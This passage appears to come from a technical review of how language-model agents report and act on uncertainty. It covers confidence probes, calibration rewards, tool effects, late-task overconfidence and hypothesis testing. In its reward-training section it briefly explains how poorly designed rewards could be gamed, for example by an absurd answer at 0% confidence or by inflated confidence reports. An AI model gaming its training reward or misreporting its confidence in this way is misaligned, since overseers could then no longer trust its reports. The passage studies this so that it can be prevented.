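When agents searched and then asked, they got past 93% of the ambiguous steps. When they guessed, they got past 57% after little searching and 52% after a lot. Tao and colleagues infer that an agent that keeps searching has often noticed several candidates but fails to ask the user. But it may also keep searching because it has found nothing, and we can't tell which from the record of its actions. Agents probably also search longer on harder steps, which could explain the small difference between the two guessing rates. The advantage of asking is too large to explain this way, but it depends on a simulated user who always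 has the decisive clue. A real user who vaguely remembers a film may not know which of two versions they saw.

The models were best at detecting requests that contained a factual error, because the search results contradicted the error. They did worse when several people or products fitted the description, or when the user hadn't said how to rank the candidates. In those cases every search result agrees with the request, so an agent that asks only when it finds a contradiction will never ask. It has to notice that two candidates fit equally well and that more searching won't determine which one the user wants.

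## Reading the source from internal activity and training better reports

When an agent says it is 70% sure, the number could reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer, although people usually take it as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. If it does reflect readiness, splitting the 70% by source would divide up that readiness instead of the estimated chance of being right.

### What a stated confidence measures

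Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this in two stages. A language model first answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence before being told that it could withdraw the answer. In the second stage, it was shown its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain. Kumaran also recorded the token probability that the model had given to its chosen option, rescaled using other questions to calibrate it.

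For each type of confidence, Kumaran measured how often a random right answer scored higher than a random wrong one, and how often a random answer the model committed to scored higher than one it withdrew. Guessing gives 50% on both measures. For four models that answered without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, stated confidence on a ten-step scale was higher for the right answer in 53% to 65% of pairs, and token probabilities were higher in 62% to 80%. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model committed to an answer than whether the answer was right, by a median of 13 points. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

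That gap proves little on its own. A perfectly calibrated agent might be 60% sure of half its answers and 80% sure of the rest, and withdraw every answer in the 60% group. Its confidence would perfectly predict which answers it withdraws, but given one right and one wrong answer, would pick out the right one only 62% of the time. The gap would be 38 points, though nothing is wrong with the agent's reports.

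To address this problem, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence everything that the token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the decision, with a median of 64%, but predicted correctness no better than guessing, at 49%. When Kumaran instead removed from the token probabilities everything that the stated confidence could account for, what remained predicted correctness at 69% and the decision at 63%.

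Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is largely a sign of readiness to commit to an answer. The results show that part of it is unrelated to correctness and linked to the decision, but a mistaken belief about being right would produce the same pattern. For example, a model that overrates its knowledge of chess history will state high confidence in wrong answers on the subject and will also commit to them. The analysis doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, and under either one the raw number is a poor guide to correctness.

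Gemma 4's internal activity showed the same imbalance. Kumaran trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would later keep its answer or abstain, and whether the answer was correct. Just after the model answered, and before it had seen the option to abstain, the probes scored 94% for the decision and 66% for correctness. Just before it answered, they scored only 68% and 53%.

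The gap also appeared in 15 of 16 tests of models that reason at length, with a median of 16 points. But for these models, token probabilities are not clearly better than stated confidence, which was better at identifying right answers in four of the seven tests where Kumaran could compare them. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it down, so the probability of that last word contains little information about uncertainty during its reasoning.

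### Whether agents act on their confidence

There is causal evidence that confidence affects what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated them with a fifth option to abstain. The model abstained on 56.6% of them. Its token probabilities from the first round predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty did. Adding its stated confidence improved the prediction further, even though stated confidence was a worse guide than the token probabilities to which answers were right.

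To test causation, they subtracted Gemma 3 27B's average activations on low-confidence questions from its average activations on high-confidence ones. Researchers call this difference a direction, and adding it to a model's activations is called steering. At full strength, steering towards high confidence reduced abstention on new questions to 7.0%, and steering towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

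The direction clearly controls abstention, but it may not represent only confidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly represent the choice to abstain. They also attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the answers. Some of this is true by construction, because the model always picks the option with the highest probability.

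Models also respond to an explicit confidence threshold, though loosely. When researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if it was less than T% sure, it abstained more as T rose. But when its confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma 3 rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the instruction.

Other experiments have found much weaker links between confidence and action. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, measured the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then gave them three chances to act on it:

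- *Betting.* The models bet on future events at market odds. A model that thinks an event 60% likely should bet on it if the market gives it 40%. No model bet on the side its own confidence favoured more than 79% of the time.
- *Searching.* The models could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure of an answer. Most searched somewhat more when their confidence was lower, but for some there was almost no relationship.
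- *Facing a challenge.* A user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended ones they doubted.

GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin, so they were able to do the betting task. Seeing the market's odds could reasonably change a model's probability estimate for an event, but moving that estimate part of the way towards the market's should make the bet smaller, not reverse it. Better calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, although seven models are too few to estimate it well.

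Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the cost of a mistake. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer cost λ points. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c), so answering is worthwhile only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. Yet models answered nearly every question in HLE, a very hard exam, however large the penalty was. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Their stated confidence also stayed the same, as an honest report should, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right. Wang and colleagues instead describe this as a lack of cost-awareness.

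Wang and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a program withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. The scores below are averages for penalties of 10 or more, scaled by the size of the penalty:

| Model | Model decides | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
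| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The program helped every model a great deal, but they all still did worse than an agent that never answered, which would have scored zero. Applying the right threshold doesn't correct inflated confidence, and Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average, with an expected calibration error of 0.499.

These findings are more compatible than they seem. Kumaran and colleagues studied which answers a model withdraws, while Wang and colleagues studied how many it withdraws. A model that always withdrew its least confident 5% of answers would show a strong link between confidence and abstention, even though it ignored every penalty. GPT-4o was also given its threshold as a percentage, whereas the models in the penalty test had to work theirs out. Confidence seems to influence what models do, but they are bad at adjusting how much confidence they require before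 acting. This doesn't explain the reversed bets, where the model's action contradicted its stated belief.

### What a larger model would know

Internal activity may also contain information about why a model is unsure. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of a model's ignorance by comparing its predictions with a much larger model's on the same text. If only the smaller model is unsure, it probably lacks some knowledge, but if both are unsure, the text itself is probably unpredictable. For example, "The chemical symbol for tungsten is" has one right continuation, which a small model may not know, whereas even a perfect model would have to divide its probability among many words after "For lunch I had".

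Ahdritz and colleagues trained small linear probes on a model's activations to predict where a larger model would be more confident. The probes were accurate, and those trained on one type of text also worked on others. A method that needed no training labels also had some success. A model's activations therefore contain some information about whether its uncertainty comes from ignorance.

But the larger model is only a stand-in for the truth, so the comparison counts a fact that neither model knows as unpredictable and a confident error by the larger model as knowledge. Both models also see the same text, so in the server outage the larger one would also give 70% in all three cases. Like the entropy formula, the comparison would class the uncertainty from an unread log as irreducible.

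### Directions for different kinds of doubt

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, looked for several sources at once. Their method uses a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that it passes from layer to layer as it processes each word. An existing tool called the J-lens estimates how a small change in the hidden state would affect the words the model is disposed to produce. Each word in the vocabulary therefore has its own direction. The method has four steps:

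1. Take published lists of words that express uncertainty or certainty, and sort them into four categories: ambiguity ("unclear"), incompleteness ("unknown"), conflicting evidence ("contradictory") and general uncertainty ("doubtful").
2. Use the J-lens to find the direction for each word.
3. In each category, average the directions of the uncertain words and subtract the average for the certain ones, such as "doubtless" and "undisputed".
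4. Adjust the four resulting directions so that they are perpendicular.

The method doesn't use examples of right and wrong answers. A hidden state that points along the "incompleteness" direction is supposed to mean that the model is registering a lack of information.

Most of the validation tests whether the directions can detect wrong answers, not whether they identify sources of uncertainty. Braun and colleagues combined the four directions into one score and multiplied it by the average entropy of the model's word choices. In tests of three reasoning models on four sets of questions, a random wrong answer scored higher than a random right one 71% of the time. Counting the words and word fragments the model had generated reached 69%, because models write more when they are struggling. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, counting fell to 52%, while their score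 reached 69% and word entropy alone 66%. The directions help to detect errors, but the score merges all four, so it doesn't test whether their labels are right.

A smaller experiment did examine the labels. The researchers wrote twelve pairs of prompts for each category, one with a problem and one that resolved it. In one pair, the handling charge for a shipment "was never recorded" in the first prompt and was 85 pounds in the second. For each category, they averaged the differences between the paired prompts' hidden states and used the J-lens to find which words the result favoured. In Qwen3.5, the average difference favoured words meaning "cannot" and "unable to" for missing information, "controversial" and "contentious" for conflicting evidence, and "ambiguous" and "uncertainties" for ambiguity. The prompts avoided such vocabulary, so the model seems to distinguish these situations internally.

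However, the directions found from the ambiguous, conflicting and incomplete prompts were not sharply distinct. Their cosine similarities were between 0.51 and 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. These directions also came from the prompts themselves, so the experiment didn't test the ones built from word lists. The published scores don't show how often the word-list directions identify the right source in a new question, which an engineer would need to know before relying on them.

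Braun and colleagues also tested the word-list directions causally, by adding each one to Qwen3.5's hidden states while it read a prompt. The model began to hesitate even over simple questions, which shows that the directions affect how much doubt it expresses. But the evidence that they represent different kinds of uncertainty consists of individual examples, and a direction built from words like "ambiguous" may simply make the model talk about ambiguity. A causal test of the labels would count, over many prompts, how often the ambiguity direction leads to clarifying questions and the incompleteness direction to requests for missing facts, and how often the reverse happens.

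Even correct labels would not separate some important sources. "Incompleteness" covers both missing information and missing knowledge, so an unread log and a forgotten fact belong to the same category. Noise has no separate category. The tool also assigns every word a share of each category, even in a confident answer. When Qwen3.5 wrote that Hamlet loved Ophelia but cruelly rejected her, the tool assigned the final word, "her", mainly to general uncertainty.

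### Where to look for uncertainty

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, explains why it can help to look inside a model. It distinguishes four places to measure uncertainty: the changes that each component makes to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the probabilities of the next word, and the meanings of the finished answers. Each is computed from the one before, so each step can lose information but not add any.

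Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. On a mathematics question, its sampled answers all agreed on the same wrong result, so a measure based on meanings found little uncertainty, but its hidden state was close to a direction associated with being unsure. On a question of opinion, the word probabilities were spread over many phrasings of a single view, so the measure based on meanings worked better. Where to measure uncertainty therefore depends on what one wants to know. They deliberately set aside the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so their scheme classifies methods by where they measure uncertainty rather than by its cause.

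Information in an agent's hidden states is useful only if a probe can read it reliably. Braun and colleagues trained several types of probe to recognise wrong answers from hidden states. On average, linear probes and small neural networks scored between 75% and 82% on the set of questions they were trained on, but only between 60% and 69% on other sets. A probe trained to recognise sources of uncertainty could have the same problem if it learns the style of the training examples instead of the source.

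### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models to give better reports. A reward based on the Brier score makes honesty the best policy. With c for the stated confidence and Y for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The model's report affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.79 for reporting 70%, 0.75 for 90% and 0.70 for 100%. The square is essential because with a reward of 1 − |c − Y|, the same reports would average 0.58, 0.66 and 0.70, and training would teach the model to report 100%.

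If the formula is also used to train the answers, a model could earn the full reward by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Adding a point for each right answer fixes this, because the expected reward for honestly reporting an answer's probability of being right, p, becomes 1 + p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The best-known method that uses a Brier reward is RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025.

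A Brier reward trains only the total confidence. In each of the three server outage cases, a report of 70% earns 0.79 on average, even if the agent gives the wrong reason for its uncertainty. Training on this reward therefore does not tend to correct the reason.

To reward an agent for giving the right reason, a trainer needs another outcome to compare the reason with. For example, the agent could predict the chance that further evidence will change its diagnosis, and the trainer could supply whatever evidence is available and apply the same squared penalty. In case A, the right prediction is 30%, because the log will show that the network was the cause in 30% of outages. In case B, it is zero, because no further evidence is available. An agent that always gave the same explanation for its 70% would lose reward in at least one of these cases. Repeated labels could provide a similar check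 where they exist.

### Training on the spread of answers

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replaced the right-or-wrong outcome with a more gradual target. They sampled several answers to each question and measured their spread with the spectral entropy that Walha and colleagues use to separate ambiguity from model uncertainty. They then used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to data, to convert each entropy into a probability that the answer is wrong. If u is the model's stated uncertainty and t is this target, the reward is

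reward = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

Scoring reports by their absolute distance from the target is safe here because the target is already a probability, so the model scores best by matching it rather than by reporting an extreme. Any report within five points of the target earns the maximum score. The researchers fixed the answers in advance, so training changed only the uncertainty reports.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and tested it on those and on school mathematics from GSM8K, which it had not trained on. The ranking figures give the chance that a random wrong answer received a higher uncertainty than a random right one:

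| Method | Calibration error, knowledge | Ranking, knowledge | Calibration error, mathematics | Ranking, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.0% | 51.9% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning before the report | 34.2% | 66.2% | 22.3% | 62.2% |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 83.4% | 33.3% | 66.9% |
| Entropy target | 7.2% | 81.5% | 3.2% | 66.7% |

The model learned to rank its answers about equally well with either reward, but the entropy target gave much better calibration. In theory, the Brier reward is highest for a calibrated model, so a calibration error of 15.7% means that training hadn't reached that ideal. This may be because a single right or wrong answer is a much noisier signal than an estimated probability. The model trained with the Brier reward was about as badly calibrated on mathematics as the untrained one, even though it ranked answers better. These results come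 from one small, fairly old model, so the entropy target's advantage may not hold for others.

The entropy target also inherits sampling's inability to detect consistent errors. The curve assigns the same target to every answer with zero entropy, so the target can be calibrated on average without distinguishing the right answers in that group from the wrong ones.

The target is also still a single total. A trainer could use the split from Walha and colleagues' method as two separate targets, but the model would then learn to reproduce the method's estimates, including its mistakes about the source. The trained report would take much less computation than sampling, but it would be no more accurate about why the model is unsure unless the trainer also had cases where the source of uncertainty was known.

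### Training better explanations

Other work rewards the reasoning behind an explanation. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on tasks in which they had to propose or choose a hypothesis. The reward was the average of three scores:

reward = (correctness + evidence coverage + direction) / 3

Correctness is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Evidence coverage is the share of the observed details that the reasoning addresses. Direction is 1 if the model reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it mixes the two. Another language model judges coverage and direction.

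One example shows the kind of error the training was meant to reduce. A man gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling, and the question is whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only on correctness chose the star and wrote that the man had seen the star's reflection in the water. The model trained with all three scores wrote that people throw coins into fountains.

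On 11 tasks not used in training, accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points over the original models and 2.7 points over models trained only on correctness. In one model's reasoning, evidence coverage rose from 33.1% to 52.9%. The model also considered more alternatives, ruled out more rivals and expressed uncertainty more often.

These results don't establish that calibration improved, because the study measured accuracy and seven features of the written reasoning, none of which compares stated confidence with a success rate. Expressing more uncertainty helps only if the model does so when it is more likely to be wrong.

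The reward also does little to encourage calibration. In case B of the outage, a disk failure explains every trace, so an agent that names the disk can earn full marks for coverage and direction, and it will be correct in 70% of cases. It gains nothing by adding that a network failure fits equally well. Salimi and colleagues avoided rewarding such qualifications directly because a model can add them everywhere without penalty. Koehler's survey found that explaining a possible event makes people overestimate its probability. Training models to explain more thoroughly might also make them overconfident, which is worth checking.

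One of the training sets, CLIMATE-FEVER, is closer to what a report on sources requires. Each claim in it is labeled by whether the evidence supports it, refutes it, is insufficient or is disputed, so a model gets credit for distinguishing missing evidence from conflicting evidence. A Brier reward on the probability of each label would also train calibration.

### When training never rewards abstention

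The usual reward for training reasoning models gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. In Wang and colleagues' formula, this means the penalty for a wrong answer is zero, so the confidence needed to answer is also zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more reward on average than admitting ignorance.

Such training might be expected to make models worse at abstaining, and Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that it did, in *AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*. Wang and colleagues cite this paper when they suggest that their own models did not respond to penalties because of a deep-seated tendency to answer. Reasoning does not make this tendency unavoidable, since the ten training updates in *AbstentionOPSD* stopped a small reasoning model from answering most of the unanswerable questions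 it had recognised.

Penalising wrong answers during training would favour abstaining when a model is unsure, but a fixed penalty teaches the model a single confidence threshold for answering. With a penalty of 1, the model should learn to answer whenever it is at least 50% sure, which may suit a quiz but not a hospital. Training a calibrated confidence report is more flexible, because each user can then set a threshold based on how serious a mistake would be and have a program enforce it.

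## Unreliable tools, long tasks and tests by action

A confidence threshold is easiest to apply when an agent gives one answer and stops. An agent that repairs software or updates a company's records may take fifty steps, and the result of each step becomes part of the input to the next. Its uncertainty can come from the model, a search engine or another agent, and a mistake at step 3 can spoil every later step.

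Long tasks also rule out some methods that work on single questions. Sampling ten answers at each of 50 steps takes 500 generations. Lin and colleagues point out that repeating a whole run may not be possible, because a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment. But an agent that can act can also run tests to find out why it is unsure.

### Five sources in an agent's work

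Lin and colleagues sort the uncertainty of agents into five sources and propose responses to each:

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the task | An instruction has several valid readings | Ask the user |
| Model ignorance | The model lacks a fact or has an outdated one | Search, or hand over the decision |
| Tools and environment | Search results contradict each other, or the agent sees only part of the situation | Verify, repeat the query or use another source |
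| Accumulation over steps | The agent misreads a file early on and builds on the error | Replan, undo some steps or intervene early |
| Other agents | Several agents agree because they share an error | Weight their claims, arbitrate or keep dissenting views |

The first two rows are the survey's versions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and agents add the other three. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues had already proposed a framework that separates uncertainty about an agent's own actions from uncertainty about what tools and users return.

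The rows overlap, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Accumulation describes how uncertainty grows, whatever its cause. *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* (2026) therefore treats the agent's workflow as a layer that connects the sources rather than as another source, and notes that uncertainty can also shrink, for example when the agent recomputes a figure. Some methods, such as UProp, described in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), split the uncertainty at each step into a part that arises there and a part inherited from earlier steps. This helps to locate where the uncertainty entered but does not explain why.

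The third row is too broad to guide action. All three cases of the server outage could fall under "tools and environment", but each calls for a different next step.

Uncertainty can also be lost when one agent passes its work to another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to compare two founders but never settles which people the question means. Its final answer still reads as a confident comparison, so an agent that checks only the answer cannot tell that anything was unclear.

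### Search engines and code interpreters

Tools affect confidence in different ways. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three set-ups: without a tool, with a prompt to use one, and after reinforcement learning on using one. The tool was a search engine for general-knowledge questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three set-ups:

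| Test and tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024, code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025, code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500, code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The model may then treat any page it finds as evidence. This explanation is plausible, but the tools were tested on different kinds of questions, so the subject matter could also explain part of the difference.

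An agent can become more confident in its wrong answers without becoming worse calibrated overall. A calibrated agent should become more confident when it finds evidence that is usually helpful, even in the minority of cases where that evidence misleads it. On Natural Questions, training with search raised accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%, and the trained model's expected calibration error was 0.528. If the model without search stated about 88% confidence on every question, its error would have been about 0.72. So search probably reduced total overconfidence on this test while making the remaining errors harder to spot. On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 0.699 with search and, by the same estimate, about 0.67 without it.

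Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to report better confidence. They started with the RLCR reward. Apart from a constant, it averages p² for an agent that honestly reports its chance p of being right, so raising p from 10% to 20% gains only 0.03. The 3B model's calibration error on Natural Questions fell to 0.091, but its accuracy fell to 22.3%. Their alternative guarantees that any right answer earns more than any wrong one:

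reward = 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − c)²] if the answer is right, and −β₂c² if it is wrong

With both weights equal to 1, honest reporting earns p + p² on average, and the same improvement in p adds 0.13. With unequal weights, the best report is no longer p. Accuracy rose to 45.5%, but the calibration error fell only to 0.303. On questions from a different dataset, the calibration error fell from 0.610 to 0.192. All the models in these experiments had 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

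### Overconfidence late in a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether agents judge their chances better as they get to know a task. They gave 499 software problems to ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked each model after every tool call to estimate its probability of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

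The Sonnet models' confidence became more informative at first because it rose quickly on problems they went on to solve. But it also rose slowly on problems they failed, and by the later steps it distinguished solved from failed problems less well than at the start. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

Lin and colleagues found late overconfidence in all four of their experiments with agents. In one, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching a small set of documents, with a limit of six steps. At each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right:

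| Step | Runs that reached it | Stated probability | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% |

The agent became less confident after step 3, but not nearly enough. Most successful runs had finished by then, so the runs that continued were mostly going badly. An agent should treat the fact that it is still working as evidence about its chances of success.

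Averaging over all steps hides errors at individual steps. The overall calibration error was 0.125, which combines underconfidence at the start with overconfidence at the end. A standard correction fitted to all steps at once reduced it to 0.028, but the corrected reports were still 41 points too high at step 6.

The drift was larger in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where agents had up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident by 12 points over the first ten steps and overconfident by 42 over the last ten. Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident by 30 points early on and by 83 at the end.

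A planning program for ALFWorld calculates how far the agent is from its goal, so Lin and colleagues could also find each run's first mistake. It came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and the models' stated confidence in the mistaken action was about 85%. In about 60% of these runs the agent later got back to as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, but no more than 10% succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps used to undo the mistake. Harder tasks probably also cause more mistakes, so some of these runs might have failed even without the mistake.

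Waiting until the final step can give a clearer confidence signal, but by then the agent may already have acted, for example by sending an email. *Last Step Matters* (2026) cites an earlier ALFWorld study in which a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one 91.3% of the time when confidence was measured at the final step, but 78.3% when it was averaged over the run.

### Why step confidences don't multiply

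Multiplying the confidences for a task's steps can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin example. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if one fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a report of 50% for each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, multiplying still gives 25%, but the task never succeeds.

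For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the steps' outcomes. It is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. Multiplying is correct if each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. In the first example, the product is 50% × 100%. But an agent may be unable to estimate this conditional chance, because an earlier mistake might not show up in its history.

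In ALFWorld, runs that succeeded at one step were more likely to succeed at others. Multiplying Qwen's success rates at each step gives a 49.0% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, but 62.2% of runs did so. For 50 steps, the figures are 13.9% and 27.4%.

Overconfidence at each step can cause much more error than this dependence. In another experiment, a model answered four unrelated mathematics problems in one conversation. It got all four right 42% of the time, but the product of its stated confidences averaged 84%. The product of its actual success rates was 37%, so correcting the confidence at each step would have removed most of the error, even without allowing for dependence.

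Multiplication also assumes that one failed step ruins the task. An agent that can retry a failed search doesn't fit that assumption, so its chance of success has to be estimated for the whole run.

### A baseline that only counts steps

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a very simple alternative, a formula that predicts success from the step number alone. They fitted it to the outcomes of other runs. Ranking is the chance that a report from a successful run is higher than one from a failed run:

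| Task and model | Ranking, stated | Ranking, step number | Brier score, stated | Brier score, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 59.1% | 56.2% | 0.251 | 0.228 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 53.3% | 75.5% | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 76.8% | 0.595 | 0.089 |

On HotpotQA, neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better, because failing runs tend to use up all 50 steps while successful ones finish early.

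Llama's ranking score of 29.3% is worse than guessing, but this may also result from its late overconfidence. The score combines reports from all steps, so if a model grows more confident as it goes on, its most confident reports will come from the longest runs, which mostly fail. Comparing only reports made at the same step would show whether Llama could tell good runs from bad ones. The Brier scores also favour the formula, which, unlike the models, learned from real outcomes.

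The result was different for Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA. Its runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number contained almost no information, and its stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number did. But its calibration error was 0.248, twice that of Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions, even though Gemini answered more of them correctly. Anyone who deploys an agent should therefore check whether its confidence reports give information that a step count doesn't on the same task.

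### Finding the source by acting

An agent can learn why it is unsure by choosing an action whose result depends on the reason. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes a suitable setting, NewtonBench, in which an agent must discover an altered law of gravitation. The agent chooses the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, and the simulator returns the force.

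Suppose the agent has measured a force of 1 at a distance of 1, and is considering two laws, one in which force falls with the square of the distance and one in which it falls with the cube. Each kind of uncertainty has its own test:

- *Noise.* The agent repeats the measurement at distance 1. If the results differ, the readings are noisy, and averaging them will help.
- *Ambiguous hypotheses.* Both laws predict a force of 1 at distance 1, so no number of repeats there can separate them. At distance 2, they predict 0.25 and 0.125.
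- *A missing observation.* If the agent doesn't know one of the masses, it has to look it up or measure it before the force can tell it much about the law.

Agreement between repeated readings is weaker evidence than it seems, because a stuck sensor gives the same reading every time. In case C of the outage, the sensor is right 70% of the time, so five more readings would all match the first with a 12% chance. The agent needs a different instrument to rule out a stuck sensor.

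For the outage, reading the log in case A has an expected information gain of 0.88 bits, while anything the agent can do in case B has an expected gain of zero. In case C, another reading has a 58% chance of indicating the disk again, which would leave 0.62 bits of uncertainty, and a 42% chance of indicating the network, which would leave 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.78 bits, so the expected gain from the reading is 0.10 bits.

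The zero in case B depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If an engineer lets it switch the server to a spare network card, and the server recovers only if the old card was at fault, the switch yields 0.88 bits of information about the cause. A restart that works equally often for either fault would give no information about the cause, even if it brought the server back.

To decide whether a test is worth running, the agent also needs to know how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose that replacing the wrong part wastes 100 minutes. Reading the log removes a 30% chance of that, so it is worth spending up to 30 minutes on. If it takes five minutes, the agent saves 25 minutes on average. In case C, taking one more reading isn't worth any time because it can't improve the repair decision, but taking two more is worth up to 8.4 minutes.

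Lin and colleagues recommend the same kind of comparison for every intervention, including stopping and asking for help:

advantage = average outcome if one intervenes − average outcome if the agent continues

They adopt this measure from earlier work because the risk of failure alone doesn't determine what to do. Two runs can be equally likely to fail, but emailing the wrong person is harder to reverse than opening the wrong file.

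The result of an action can also correct the agent's view of the source of its uncertainty. If the agent opens the log and finds traces that fit either fault, it has learned that it is in case B, not case A, and should stop searching for similar logs.

Model ignorance can also be tested, by having the model try the task. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The Claude model had learned that it fails often, but it did not get better at telling which contracts it could complete.

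All of these calculations require the agent to know how likely each result is under each hypothesis. Classical decision theory assumes that someone has specified this, but Lin and colleagues point out that language-model agents generally lack an explicit model of their environment, so they have to estimate the probabilities.

### Agents that test their own hypotheses

Several recent systems build such tests into the agent's work. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents one for company software, where an action can have effects that the software doesn't report. In the paper's example, assigning equipment to an employee silently changes its priority, and a later transfer then breaks company policy.

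Their method, WorldAbduct, looks for such hidden rules in four stages:

1. One agent reviews a finished run for changes that no tool reported, such as a setting that was off before an action and on some steps later.
2. It proposes which earlier action caused the change. Several actions may fit, which makes the hypotheses ambiguous.
3. A second agent tries out actions in a fresh copy of the environment, choosing each one in light of the results so far.
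4. It then marks the rule as verified, revises it and tests again, or leaves it unresolved. Only verified rules go into the record that guides later work.

Across four language models, the full system safely completed 5 to 15 percentage points more tasks than the strongest competing method on a benchmark of company workflows. Better record-keeping and a program that blocks actions violating known policies also contributed to that gain, so it doesn't show how often the verified rules were true.

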